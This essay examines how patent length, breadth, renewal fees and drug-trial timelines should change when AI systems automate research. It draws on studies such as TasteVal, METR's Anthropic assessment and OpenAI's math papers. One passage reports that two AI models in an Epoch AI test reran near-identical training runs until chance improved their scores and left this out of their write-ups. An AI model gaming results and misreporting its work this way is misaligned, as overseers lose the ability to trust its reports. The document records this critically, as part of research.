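# Innovation incentives and research races when research is automated

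## What exclusive rights are for, and which parts of research have sped up

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant it for a limited time, normally 20 years from the filing date, and in exchange the inventor must publish how the invention works. Patents are the best-known way to reward invention, but inventors also profit from secrecy, prizes and being first to market. Most of these arrangements took shape when inventing was slow and costly. That may no longer hold with automated research, in which AI systems do most of the work of finding, testing or proving something. This reopens old questions about how long exclusive rights should last, who should hold them, and how much of the reward the first inventor should get.

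The answers affect two races. Inventors use AI to race each other to new drugs, materials or programs, and the companies that build AI race each other to better models. A rule that matters a great deal in the first race may have little effect on the second.

### Why ideas need paying for

*Innovation* (Bryan and Williams, 2021), a survey of the economics of innovation, traces the standard argument to a 1962 article by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The first copy of an idea is expensive and every later copy is nearly free, so the efficient price is near zero. At that price, nobody recovers the cost of the first copy.

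Suppose a year's supply of a drug costs $1 to make, and ten groups of a million people each would pay at most $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $1 for it. If anyone may copy the drug, competition pushes the price to $1, everybody buys, and patients gain $45 million a year over what production costs. But the inventor earns nothing, so a firm that foresees this will not spend the $100 million it takes to create the drug. If the inventor has an exclusive right, the most profitable price is $6. Five million people buy, and the inventor makes $25 million a year and recovers the $100 million in four years, ignoring interest. The people who would have paid $5, $4, $3 or $2 now go without, even though they would have paid more than the drug costs to make. Their loss comes to $10 million a year, which economists call deadweight loss. A longer patent term, the legal life of the patent, gives firms more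 incentive to invent but makes that loss last longer.

Arrow gave two further reasons why less research gets done than would be useful. Other people build later inventions on earlier ones without paying for the inspiration. Research is also risky, and no insurer will fully cover that risk because nobody can observe how hard a researcher tried.

Other forces push research spending above the level that is best for society. In a patent race, several parties seek the same invention but only the first gets the right, and each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances. A new product may also do little except take customers from an old one, which economists call business stealing. This happens, for example, when a heart drug slightly better than its rivals captures nearly the whole market. On balance, the evidence still points to too little research. Bryan and Williams report estimates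 that put the return to society at 20% or more, and at least twice what the investing firm earns. They also stress that the gap between the two returns is hard to measure, and all the estimates come from decades in which people did the research.

### What the law offers, and what else protects an inventor

To be patented, an invention must be new and must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, a requirement called non-obviousness. Mathematical theorems and laws of nature cannot be patented. A patent's breadth determines how different a rival product must be to avoid infringing it. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, so rivals can learn how an invention works long before they may use it.

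Lawyers have debated at length whether a machine can be an inventor, and patent offices in the United States, Britain and Europe refused applications that named an AI system called DABUS. For incentives, the named inventor matters less than the cost and speed of the research. The law-review article *AI-Generated Inventions* starts from the same premise.

Some inventors rely on trade secrets instead of patents. A trade secret lasts as long as it is kept, but it does not protect against a rival who makes the same discovery independently. Drug makers also get regulatory exclusivity, which means that for a set period after approval, the regulator will not let a copy rely on the first company's trial data. In the United States this period is five years for most new drugs and twelve for biological ones. Because it starts at approval, slow trials do not shorten it. A prize pays the inventor once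 and can leave everyone free to copy the invention. Even without legal protection, a firm has three years of sales to itself if rivals need that long to match its product (the imitation lag).

Patents also encourage firms to turn inventions into products, a role that matters more as inventing gets cheaper. *AI-Generated Inventions* separates invention cost, the cost of finding a workable idea, from commercialisation cost, the cost of turning that idea into a product on sale. For medicines, commercialisation includes human testing, which a firm may decline to pay for if anyone can copy the result, even when the idea itself cost nothing. The article's evidence comes from American government laboratories before 1980, when the state usually kept ownership of inventions and licensed them to anyone. Companies had taken licences on fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held,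 against 25 to 30% of the federal patents to which companies could keep title. Part of that gap is surely selection, since companies would have claimed the promising inventions first, but selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Four quantities that can move separately

People who say that AI shortens invention cycles may mean that inventing costs less, that discovery takes less time, that bringing a discovery to market has become cheaper or quicker, or that inventions go out of date sooner.

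Suppose the drug in the example above took $20 million and four years to find, then $80 million and eight years for trials, approval and scaling up production. (Real sums are far higher.) If automated research cuts the search to $2 million and one year, the total cost falls by only 18%, to $82 million, and the firm needs about three years and three months of exclusive sales to recover it instead of four years. If the whole $100 million had been search cost, the same 90% saving would have cut the payback time to under five months. Effective exclusivity, the years in which the drug is on sale without direct copies, stays at twelve years, because the firm files for the patent when it has the compound, and trials and approval still use up eight of the 20 years. The drug also does not go out of date any sooner.

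Software can show nearly the opposite pattern. A new method for training AI models costs almost nothing to bring into use, because anyone who knows it can use it in their next training run. Inventing the method may still be expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which their research group, Epoch AI, asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Both failed, but the models' developers had released newer models before the group finished writing up the study. The method was still hard to invent, while products built on such methods were going out of date within a single research project.

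### How far each has moved by late 2026

The most careful measurement of discovery speed uses AI research tasks, so it bears on the race among AI developers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and a range of AI models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Contestants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments on one high-end chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

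The cost of invention fell more than the time it took. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run by an expert. Both had the same 40 hours of chip time, worth about $100, so nearly all the saving comes from salary.

The models now get to a good answer sooner, but the quality of their final results after 40 hours has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined published components in a new way, and none contained a component missing from the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the tasks may simply reward recombination. Even so, recombining known parts often fails the non-obviousness test. The models also depended on a clear target. When the experimenters withheld the scoring method on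 four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop.

Epoch AI's test is a check on these results because it required the models to produce something new. Owen and Bye report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal allowance, and no internet access. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until they got better results by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still fell short of its result. This is one test of one method, and newer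 models have since surpassed the two tested. Even so, it shows that the $282 leaves out the cost of checking the work, which misleading write-ups increase.

The best company-wide evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study by an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.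 This trade secrecy prevents outsiders from retracing how METR reached its estimate.

Mathematics belongs to the other race, among people and firms that use AI to discover things, and the cost of discovery there has fallen sharply. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems to attempt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equal to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, price that very roughly at $100 to $1,000 a result. The cost of invention also has to include failures, and the model attempted about eleven problems for each result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

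The averages obscure the cost of hard problems, though. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. None of these figures includes the cost of building the model. Automated research makes discovery cheap for anyone who can rent the model, but the company that built it bears a very large fixed cost.

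Computers can check mathematical proofs, an advantage few other fields share. Leech and colleagues count complete machine-checked proofs for 42% of the problems. Within four days OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which is quick for a field where referees can take years. Nobody can patent a theorem, so the reward is credit for being first, and disputes over who was first have a long history.

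In most fields people still choose what to work on. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while humans set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Political science looks similar: Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

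The stages after discovery have changed least. Robots have long run laboratory experiments, and by 2015 a system called Eve was choosing and testing compounds for early drug discovery. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that machines can now do each separate step of science and that the unsolved problem is joining the steps together. Even a perfect robot laboratory could not replace testing in patients. Trials verify a medicine as a computer check verifies a proof, but nobody has found a way to run them overnight. A trial that has to show whether people are alive after five years takes five years, however quickly the compound was found. Approval adds less time, since the US Food and Drug Administration's ordinary target for a new drug is a decision ten months after it accepts the application.

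AI is the one field where the useful life of an invention has shortened sharply. On the TasteVal trend, the model that leads the field in designing experiments is half as efficient as the new leader three months later. A drug keeps its value much longer, partly because any better drug has to get through its own trials. In the 18 months before a patent office publishes an application, the TasteVal trend would run through six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. The trend rests on less than a year of data and may well slow down, but even at a third of the pace, the leading model would be four times as efficient as the one in the application by the time it was published.

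## How long a patent should last when inventing becomes cheap

The 20-year patent term comes from precedent and compromise, not calculation. Early American law copied the 14 years of English law, roughly the time it took to train two successive sets of apprentices, and Congress later settled on 17 years as a compromise. Abrams (2009), in *Did TRIPS Spur Innovation?*, quotes the economist William Nordhaus's calculation that 17 years was long enough to train 2.43 successive apprentices. In 1995 the United States changed the term to 20 years, counted from filing instead of grant. According to *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026), the switch lengthened most patents and discouraged "submarine patents", which owners kept pending for years so that they surfaced only after an industry had come to depend on the invention.

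Nordhaus also gave the first formal account, in 1969, of how long a patent should last. The best term is the one at which the harm from another year of monopoly prices on inventions that firms would have made anyway equals the benefit from the new inventions that the extra year would bring about. Automated research changes several quantities in this comparison, and some of the changes give no reason to shorten the term.

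### What one more year does

Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate Nordhaus's model as a choice among possible inventions. An invention costs c to develop and bring to market, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the firm earns a profit of π a year until the patent expires after t years or the invention goes out of date after T years, whichever comes first. The firm goes ahead if

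p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c

where min(t, T) is the smaller of the two periods. Suppose p is 0.5, π is $10 million and c is $60 million. The firm can expect $5 million for each year of exclusivity, so it needs 12 years to break even.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that research takes no time and that copying drives the profit to zero on the day the patent expires. It also assumes that profits grow at the rate of interest, so late earnings count as much as early ones. Real firms discount the distant future, often more heavily than society should, so the last years of a long patent encourage them less than the formula implies.

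A smaller version of the drug described earlier, with all dollar amounts cut to two-fifths, shows how a patent affects society. Sold at cost, the drug is worth $18 million a year to society. Under patent it is worth $14 million a year, including the firm's $10 million profit, so the deadweight loss is $4 million a year. If the drug stays useful for 30 years, its expected value when sold at cost is 0.5 × 30 × $18 million, or $270 million. Subtracting the expected deadweight loss over a 12-year patent (0.5 × 12 × $4 million, or $24 million) and the $60 million cost leaves society with $186 million.

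Lengthening the term by a year then has two effects:

Benefit = the number of extra inventions × the average value of those inventions to society

Cost = the expected yearly deadweight loss on every invention that firms would have made anyway and that is still useful when the old term ends

The first factor in the benefit depends on the term elasticity, which economists usually measure as the percentage rise in research spending for each year added to the patent term.

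Suppose firms have 100 ideas like this drug, identical except that the cheapest costs $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $100 million. With a 12-year term, firms pursue the 60 cheapest. A thirteenth year adds the five ideas that cost $61 million to $65 million, each worth about $180 million to society, for a total gain of about $900 million. The extra year also costs society an expected $2 million on each of the 60 drugs it would have had anyway, or $120 million in total. Lengthening the term remains worthwhile up to 20 years, when firms pursue all 100 ideas. Each year beyond that costs society $200 million and adds no new drugs.

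### The argument for shorter patents

If automated research halves c to $30 million, the firm in the example needs six years of patent protection instead of 12. If it halves the cost of all 100 ideas, the best term falls from 20 years to ten, which is enough for firms to pursue every idea. The same inventions reach patients, and society avoids ten years of deadweight loss on each.

This is the case for shorter patents at its simplest. It depends on four claims:

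1. Automated research lowers the whole cost of an invention, including the cost of bringing it to market.
2. Inventions stay useful for as long as they did before.
3. Few valuable ideas remain just out of reach of the present term.
4. A patent keeps rivals out until it expires, so a longer term means more profit.

All four may hold for some kinds of invention, but each fails for others.

### How much of the cost falls

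Suppose that $10 million of the $60 million in the example goes on finding the drug. If automated research cuts that part by 90%, the total falls to $51 million and the firm needs a patent of 10.2 years instead of 12. The required term falls by the percentage saved on discovery multiplied by discovery's share of the total cost, which here is 90% of one-sixth, or 15%. In software, discovery may make up nearly all of the cost, so the same saving could shorten the required term by almost 90%.

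de Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, draws much the same line, and warns that where ideas become cheap, patents risk handing out windfalls for things that would have appeared without them.

The cost of building the AI system complicates the comparison. In *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse and two colleagues suggest treating the system and everything it invents as one "mega invention", with a high fixed cost and a low cost for each further result. If a system cost $1 billion to build and produced 1,000 patentable inventions, each would have to earn $1 million on average to cover the system, on top of its own costs. An inventor who rents the system pays towards this through the rental price, so how far c falls for that inventor depends on competition among AI developers as well as on their technology.

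*AI-Generated Inventions* gives several reasons to expect problems with the obvious response to unevenly falling costs, which is a shorter patent term for inventions made by an AI system than for the rest. Applicants would describe their work so as to get the longer term. They did something similar in 2000, when the US patent office gave applications on business methods an extra round of review and applicants reworded theirs to avoid it. A separate term would also distort firms' choice of research method. A company developing a vaccine ought to use whichever is cheaper, human pharmacologists or an AI system, but a longer patent for the human route would give it a reason to choose that route even when it cost more. Legislators would also have to write the categories, and the industries that stood to gain would lobby hardest.

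If all inventions get the same patent term, the costly ones limit how short it can be. In the example, a six-year term would suit the drug whose whole cost had halved, but the firm whose trials still brought its total cost to $51 million would give up, and society would lose an invention worth close to $200 million.

### When inventions go out of date sooner

Suppose c halves to $30 million but the product goes out of date after five years, often because the next improvement replaces it. Over those five years the firm can expect 0.5 × 5 × $10 million, or $25 million. No patent term makes this invention worth pursuing, because min(t, T) never exceeds five. A grant or tax credit of a little over $5 million would close the gap, and a prize could do the same.

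In this situation, a shorter term also doesn't benefit society. An extra year of protection does harm only if the invention is still useful when the patent would otherwise expire, so for a product that is useful for five years, it makes no difference whether the law grants 10 years or 20. Cutting the term to four years would take away a fifth of an already inadequate reward.

AI development looks like the clearest example. At the pace of the TasteVal results, a patent on a training method will usually last many years after the method is obsolete, so changing the patent term would barely affect the race among AI developers. The term still matters for inventors who use AI in medicine.

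### Ideas just out of reach

The conclusion depended on the list of 100 ideas stopping at $100 million. Suppose the list continued, with one idea for every further million dollars. If automated research halves all the costs, ideas that used to cost $100 million to $200 million now cost $50 million to $100 million. At any given patent term, firms pursue twice as many ideas as before, so another year of patents causes twice as much deadweight loss. But the extra year also brings in twice as many new ideas, ten instead of five. The best term stays the same because the benefit and the cost of an extra year both double.

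Whether cheap invention calls for shorter patents therefore depends partly on how many worthwhile ideas lie beyond the present limit. Nobody has a good measure of this because, as Budish and colleagues explain, it would require counting inventions that were scientifically possible but that no firm brought to market.

The ideas at the limit may also be unusually valuable. Budish and colleagues give the example of disease prevention, where a firm may capture only a small part of a medicine's value to society. Suppose the drug with the $60 million cost is a preventive worth $100 million a year when sold at cost, with the same $10 million profit and $4 million deadweight loss. Society's expected gain is then about $1.4 billion, as much as the expected cost of one more patent year on 700 ordinary drugs. Losing a handful of such medicines would cancel the savings from a shorter term on a whole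 industry's output. Brookings (2020), a research institute in Washington, noted in a policy proposal that drugs with long trials, including many preventives, already get less effective exclusivity than others.

### Rivals who invent around the patent

A patent covers a particular product or method, so a competitor may sell something different that does the same job. Nordhaus's model has no such competitor. Gallini (1992) added one in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation* and found that a longer term can leave the inventor no better off.

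Suppose a drug earns its maker $12 million a year while it has the market to itself. A rival can develop a substitute for $50 million, after which each company earns $5 million a year. Because the rival can copy the original for nothing once the patent expires, developing a substitute is worthwhile only if at least ten years remain on the patent. If the patent term is just under ten years, the rival stays out and the inventor earns almost $120 million. If the term is 20 years, the rival enters at once and the inventor earns only $100 million. Roughly doubling the term has reduced the inventor's reward, and the rival has spent $50 million on a substitute whose only benefit to patients is a lower price.

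If automated research cuts the cost of the substitute to $10 million, two remaining years are enough to make developing it worthwhile. A term short enough to keep rivals out would then give the inventor less than $24 million. A long term would give the inventor even less if anyone is free to develop a substitute, because rivals would keep entering until the latest of them barely covered its $10 million. The inventor, selling a similar product at a similar price, would also earn about $10 million over the whole term. No patent term t would then reward an invention that costs $30 million.

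This effect is weaker for drugs than the example suggests, because a different compound needs its own trials, a cost that software doesn't have. If finding the compound accounted for $10 million of the rival's $50 million, cutting that part by 90% would still leave $41 million to pay, and inventing around would be worthwhile only if the patent had at least 8.2 years left.

Izhak, Saxell and Takalo (2020), in *Optimal Patent Policy for Pharmaceutical Industry*, tested Gallini's idea on American drugs. US law lets generic drug makers apply to sell a copy before the patent expires by arguing that the patent is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. The economists used two legal changes that altered the effective length of some patents and hardly affected others. The first shortened patents that had spent at least three years in examination by 17% relative to the rest, and successful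 early challenges to them fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. The second lengthened patents with long examinations by 10%, and successful challenges rose by seven percentage points. Overall, one more year of patent length raised early generic entry by roughly five percentage points.

Broader claims reduced entry by about two points. Izhak and colleagues based that estimate on differences in how generous individual examiners are, and they do not regard it as conclusive. They recommend shorter but broader drug patents. Their data fit Gallini's prediction that longer patents attract more challengers, though suing over a patent's validity is different from inventing a substitute, and cheaper research would help a challenger much more with inventing than with suing.

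### Length or breadth

Governments can reward an inventor with a long patent or a broad one, and economists have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. Much of the disagreement arises because they define breadth differently. Gallini defines it as a rival's cost of getting around the patent. *Patent Length and Breadth as Policy Instruments* (Meller, 2022) quotes Richard Gilbert and Carl Shapiro, who in 1990 equated breadth with the patent holder's power to raise the price. Paul Klemperer defined it that same year as the range of similar products the patent covers.

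Gilbert and Shapiro favoured narrow patents that last forever. The drug from the opening section, which costs $1 to make and has to earn back $100 million, illustrates their reasoning. At the monopoly price of $6, the firm recovers the money in four years, and deadweight loss totals $40 million. If a narrow patent lets in enough similar products to hold the price to $3, recovery takes six years and three months, but deadweight loss falls to about $6 million. At $2, recovery takes just over 11 years and there is no deadweight loss, because the only people who go without would not have paid more than the drug costs to make. Deadweight loss grows faster than profit as the price rises, so society loses less when the firm collects its reward slowly.

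This calculation assumes that similar products cost nothing to develop. In Gallini's model, rivals have to spend money to develop them, and a long patent gives them time to earn it back. Gallini therefore recommends the reverse, with patents broad enough to prevent any imitation but lasting only long enough to give the intended reward. In Klemperer's model, a narrow patent drives some customers to inferior substitutes, and a broad one with a high price makes others go without, so the better choice depends on which loss is larger.

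More recent theory has not settled how long a patent should last. Meller reviewed ten years of models and found that the best length was finite in some and infinite in others, while the best breadth ranged from the minimum to the maximum.

If breadth means the cost of getting around a patent, automated research narrows existing patents without any change in the law. A claim that cost a rival $50 million to avoid in 2020 may cost $10 million to avoid now. Where rivals can enter freely, a longer term would not make up for this, because the inventor's earnings would stay close to the $10 million cost of entry. Broader claims would make up for it, which favours Gallini's side of the dispute in fields such as software. But broader claims also restrict people who want to improve on the invention, an effect that Izhak and colleagues leave out of their calculation.

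### Measured responses to a longer term

The most important number in Nordhaus's model is how much extra research a longer patent brings about. Budish and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nearly half a century of work had produced "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this. Governments rarely change the patent term, and when they do, they usually change much else as well.

Japanese patents had traditionally covered a single narrow claim each, and a 1988 reform let applicants put many claims into one patent. Sakakibara and Branstetter, in *Do stronger patents induce more innovation?*, followed 307 Japanese firms and found no rise in research spending or inventions that they could plausibly credit to the reform. Patent managers told them that protection had become broader, so the result is evidence about the effect of broader patents. It is much weaker evidence about longer patents,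 because only drug makers got extra time, up to five years to make up for safety testing.

Other studies of national reforms, including one covering 60 countries over 150 years, also found no measurable rise in domestic research. Budish and colleagues doubt that such studies could have detected a rise, because a firm that sells worldwide gains little from a few extra years of protection in one small country, and if a large country lengthened its patents, foreign firms would respond as well as domestic ones.

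The American change of 1995 was larger, and it affected fields differently. It followed from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). Patents had run for 17 years from grant and now ran for 20 years from filing, so an application gained a year of protection if examination took two years and lost a year if it took four. Abrams compared fields with quick and slow examination before and after the change. Fields that gained 114 days more than others had about seven more patents a month, weighted by how often later patents cited them, on an average of 34. That is a 21% increase, which Budish and colleagues calculate is equivalent to 66% for a full year of added protection.

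Abrams called the size of this effect "inordinately high". A good explanation is that applicants who stood to gain little from the new rule, or to lose, had six months' notice and could rush to file under the old one. Their filings then dropped after the deadline, which made filings in other fields appear to surge. Filings did bunch up just before June 1995. Abrams excluded two months of data around that date, but the effect on citation-weighted patents is no longer statistically significant when the comparison extends beyond six months on either side. More filings also don't necessarily mean more research, because a longer term makes it more attractive to patent work that a firm has already done.

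Bertolotti (2022) reexamined the same event in *Patent Length, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities* and argued that American companies had expected it. They had known the likely terms since 1992, when representatives of IBM and Motorola, among others, signed a report recommending the change. Measured from that date, firms patented less in fields that were due to gain protection, apparently because they held back projects until the longer term arrived. They kept patenting less afterwards, which Bertolotti attributes to a lack of recent patents for other inventors to learn from. After correcting for that shortage, Bertolotti finds that each 1% of extra length increases patenting by about 3% in the short run.

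A growth model that Bertolotti fitted to these data implies a much smaller long-run response, with 0.35% more innovation for each 1% increase in patent length. Adding one year to a 20-year patent would therefore raise innovation by about 1.75%. In the model, the best term is 28 years, or 23 if patents sometimes block later inventions. These figures should be treated with caution because the uncorrected data show a fall, and the positive effect appears only after the adjustment. The model also implies that announcing a move to 28 years five months in advance would wipe out all the gains in output, and legislatures seldom change patent law with less notice than that.

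Budish and colleagues estimate from cancer research that a patent term one year longer would raise research spending by 7 to 24%. Firms invest more where trials are shorter, and shorter trials leave more of the patent to run. The estimate assumes that the longer remaining patent is the only reason for the extra investment. The researchers call this assumption very strong, because firms like quick results for other reasons too, so the range is better read as an upper bound.

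The main recent evidence comes from China. In 2012 its patent office began to fast-track some applications in fields such as clean energy, information technology and biotechnology, promising a decision within a year. Because the expiry date stayed the same, an earlier grant gave firms more years of enforceable protection. Zhang, Zhu and Liu (2024), in *Patent length and innovation*, found that affected firms filed 30% more applications and that their patents received 4.8% more citations. But getting a patent sooner also helps firms to raise money and to sue, so the study cannot separate the effect of longer protection from the effect of an earlier grant. The government had also chosen these industries for promotion, and the increase was concentrated in firms with strong political connections.

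The disagreement among these estimates matters because it affects whether a longer patent is worthwhile in the earlier example. If the list of ideas continues past $100 million, then at a 20-year term the next idea is worth about $130 million to society, and an extra patent year costs $2 million on each drug that firms would have made anyway. The extra year is therefore worthwhile if it yields about 1.5% more inventions. The Japanese result, if it applied to length, would fall below that threshold, Bertolotti's long-run figure is just above it, and the other estimates are far above it. The threshold comes from invented numbers, but the example shows that even a small response can justify a long term when each new invention is worth much more than a year's deadweight loss.

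All the estimates come from a time when people did the research, and automation should change the elasticity differently in different fields. Where trials and approval are most of the cost, c hardly changes, so the elasticity will probably stay about the same. Where discovery was the main expense, most ideas will soon be worth pursuing even with a short patent, so extra years will add fewer inventions than they used to.

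In *Who Cares About Patents?*, Sukhatme and Cramer (2019) examined 407,707 American patents filed between 1994 and 1996 to see which applicants moved faster once delay began to shorten the patent term. Applicants sped up by about 4% on average. Drug and chemical firms were among the most responsive, and makers of mechanical products were less so. Some software and computer applicants also sped up, so the industries that value the last years of a patent are not always the expected ones. These results measure what the extra years are worth to owners, who may value them for licence fees and lawsuits on old ideas. They do not show that owners would have done less research without those years.

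### Shortening patents under a 20-year minimum

Members of the World Trade Organization cannot cut the patent term to ten years without breaching the TRIPS agreement. Article 33 requires them to protect patented inventions for at least 20 years from filing. TRIPS also forbids discrimination by field of technology, so a special short term for software would breach both rules. *AI-Generated Inventions* warns that a separate regime for machine-made inventions might also conflict with the agreement. Changing the minimum would require more than 160 members to renegotiate it.

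But TRIPS does not require owners to keep their patents for the full term. Most countries charge renewal fees, also called maintenance fees, and a patent lapses if its owner stops paying them. Zhang and colleagues describe an owner who compares the fee with the income from the patent each year. The fee rises as the patent ages, while the income falls as the invention becomes outdated, and the owner lets the patent lapse once the fee exceeds the income.

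Current renewal fees are too low to matter much to the owner of a valuable patent. Owners pay every year in Europe but only three times over a patent's life in the United States, and Sukhatme and Cramer put the fees in the hundreds or low thousands of dollars. Sakakibara and Branstetter report that under Japan's 1996 schedule, renewing a patent for its full life cost about 1.3 million yen (some $11,000 at the exchange rate they used), plus a charge for each claim.

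A steeper fee schedule would shorten many patents. Suppose the fee is $5,000 in the first year and rises by $5,000 each year. A software patent that earns $200,000 in its first year and half as much each year afterwards brings in $25,000 in year four, which still covers the $20,000 fee. In year five it brings in $12,500 against a fee of $25,000, so the owner drops it. The owner of the drug that earns $10 million a year keeps its patent through year 20, when the $100,000 fee is 1% of the drug's earnings. Owners decide which patents are worth renewing, so nobody has to determine which inventions came from an AI system.

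Renewal fees sort patents by income, but the argument for shorter patents was about the cost of inventing. An idea that cost almost nothing to find and earns $10 million a year would stay protected for 20 years, although a much shorter patent would have been enough incentive to find it. Most of the deadweight loss comes from successful products like this one. The patents that lapse early earn little, so they were probably not raising prices much.

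Fees do more good against large numbers of minor patents, which automated research makes cheap to produce. A company that holds 1,000 patents mainly to obstruct competitors would pay $50 million in the tenth year under the schedule above, so it would have to decide which of them were worth $50,000. Governments can raise fees considerably without violating TRIPS, which lets them require "reasonable procedures and formalities" of patent owners. But forcing the $10 million drug off patent after ten years would take a fee of more than $10 million a year, which a World Trade Organization panel would probably not accept as a formality.

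## The years between invention and market

Medicines never go on sale the day their patent begins, although the calculations so far assumed that products do. The 20-year patent term runs from the filing date, and drug firms almost always file before they start testing in people. If trials and approval take 12 years, the firm has eight years of sales under patent, and shortening them to six years would raise that to 14 without any change in the law.

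Faster discovery alone does not give a firm more time to sell a drug under patent. Suppose automated research finds a compound in 2027 that chemists would have found in 2030. The firm files its patent three years earlier, so after 12 years of trials it starts selling in 2039 instead of 2042, and the patent expires in 2047 instead of 2050. Patients get the drug and its cheap copies sooner, but the firm still has eight years of sales under patent. Finding compounds too quickly can even shorten that period. If the firm can afford to test only two at a time, the rest wait while their patents run, and a compound that waits four years before its 12 years of trials has only four years of sales under patent.

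Waiting to file a patent is rarely safe. A rival may file first, and a firm's own publications can make its invention too well known to patent (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*). In a recent American case, a patent tribunal counted a published trial plan, which contained no results, against patents held by Johns Hopkins University (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025, *Missing Markets for Innovation*).

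American law restores some of the patent time lost during trials. Since 1984, a qualifying drug has earned an extra half-year of patent for each year in trials, up to five extra years, but not beyond 14 years after approval. Regulatory exclusivity runs alongside the patent and ensures at least five years of protection after approval, or 12 for biological drugs. The table shows the result for a drug whose maker files for a patent on the day trials begin.

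| Years of trials and approval | Patent alone | Patent with extension | Ordinary drug, all protections | Biological drug, all protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 18 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

With the extension, any programme lasting six to 11 years leaves the same 14 years of exclusive sales. Halving a 12-year programme would therefore add only one year of exclusivity in the United States, although the firm would start earning six years sooner. Losing patent time during development does the most harm to the slowest projects, such as drugs that prevent a disease.

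Real drugs do not fit the table neatly, partly because firms often file for patents well before trials begin, and patents are not extended to make up for those years. In the 2025 study of 990 drugs approved between 1985 and 2014, the median drug had 8.4 years on the market before its first patent expired or a generic copy won approval. Later patents and regulatory exclusivity brought the median to 13.4 years, which the economists treat as an upper bound.

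### Evidence from cancer trials

If long trials discourage research, some drugs were never developed, and nobody can count them. Cancer drugs allow an indirect test because their trials vary in length. Researchers usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients survive longer without it. Budish and colleagues give two prostate cancer trials as examples. One followed patients whose cancer had spread for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The other followed patients whose cancer had not spread for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all. A company paid for the short trial, and the American government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

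The economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, each defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and the pattern held after they adjusted for the number of patients. About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant organs, were alive after five years, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. For localised cancer, the figures were about 70% and 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

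Leukaemias and lymphomas help to rule out two other explanations for this pattern: that early cancers offer fewer promising ideas, and that patients with advanced cancer will pay more. For these blood cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, in this case based on blood cell counts, so a trial can finish quickly even if patients live for many years. Blood cancers had more than twice as many trials as other cancers with similar survival rates, or 60 to 80% more after adjustment for market size, and their trials did not become scarcer as survival rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had no more trials than the others. If blood cancers were easier to study, they should have had more trials there too.

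Society also prefers quick results, so a shortage of slow trials doesn't prove that firms are too impatient. To test this, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that ran for more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

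Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that the registry is a non-random subset of a larger government database and gives a biased picture of cancer research. Sponsor information is also missing for about half the trials. These gaps would distort the public-private comparison if the registry missed private trials of early cancers more often than private trials of late ones. Budish and colleagues assume that it does not. The blood-cancer comparison doesn't depend on sponsor information.

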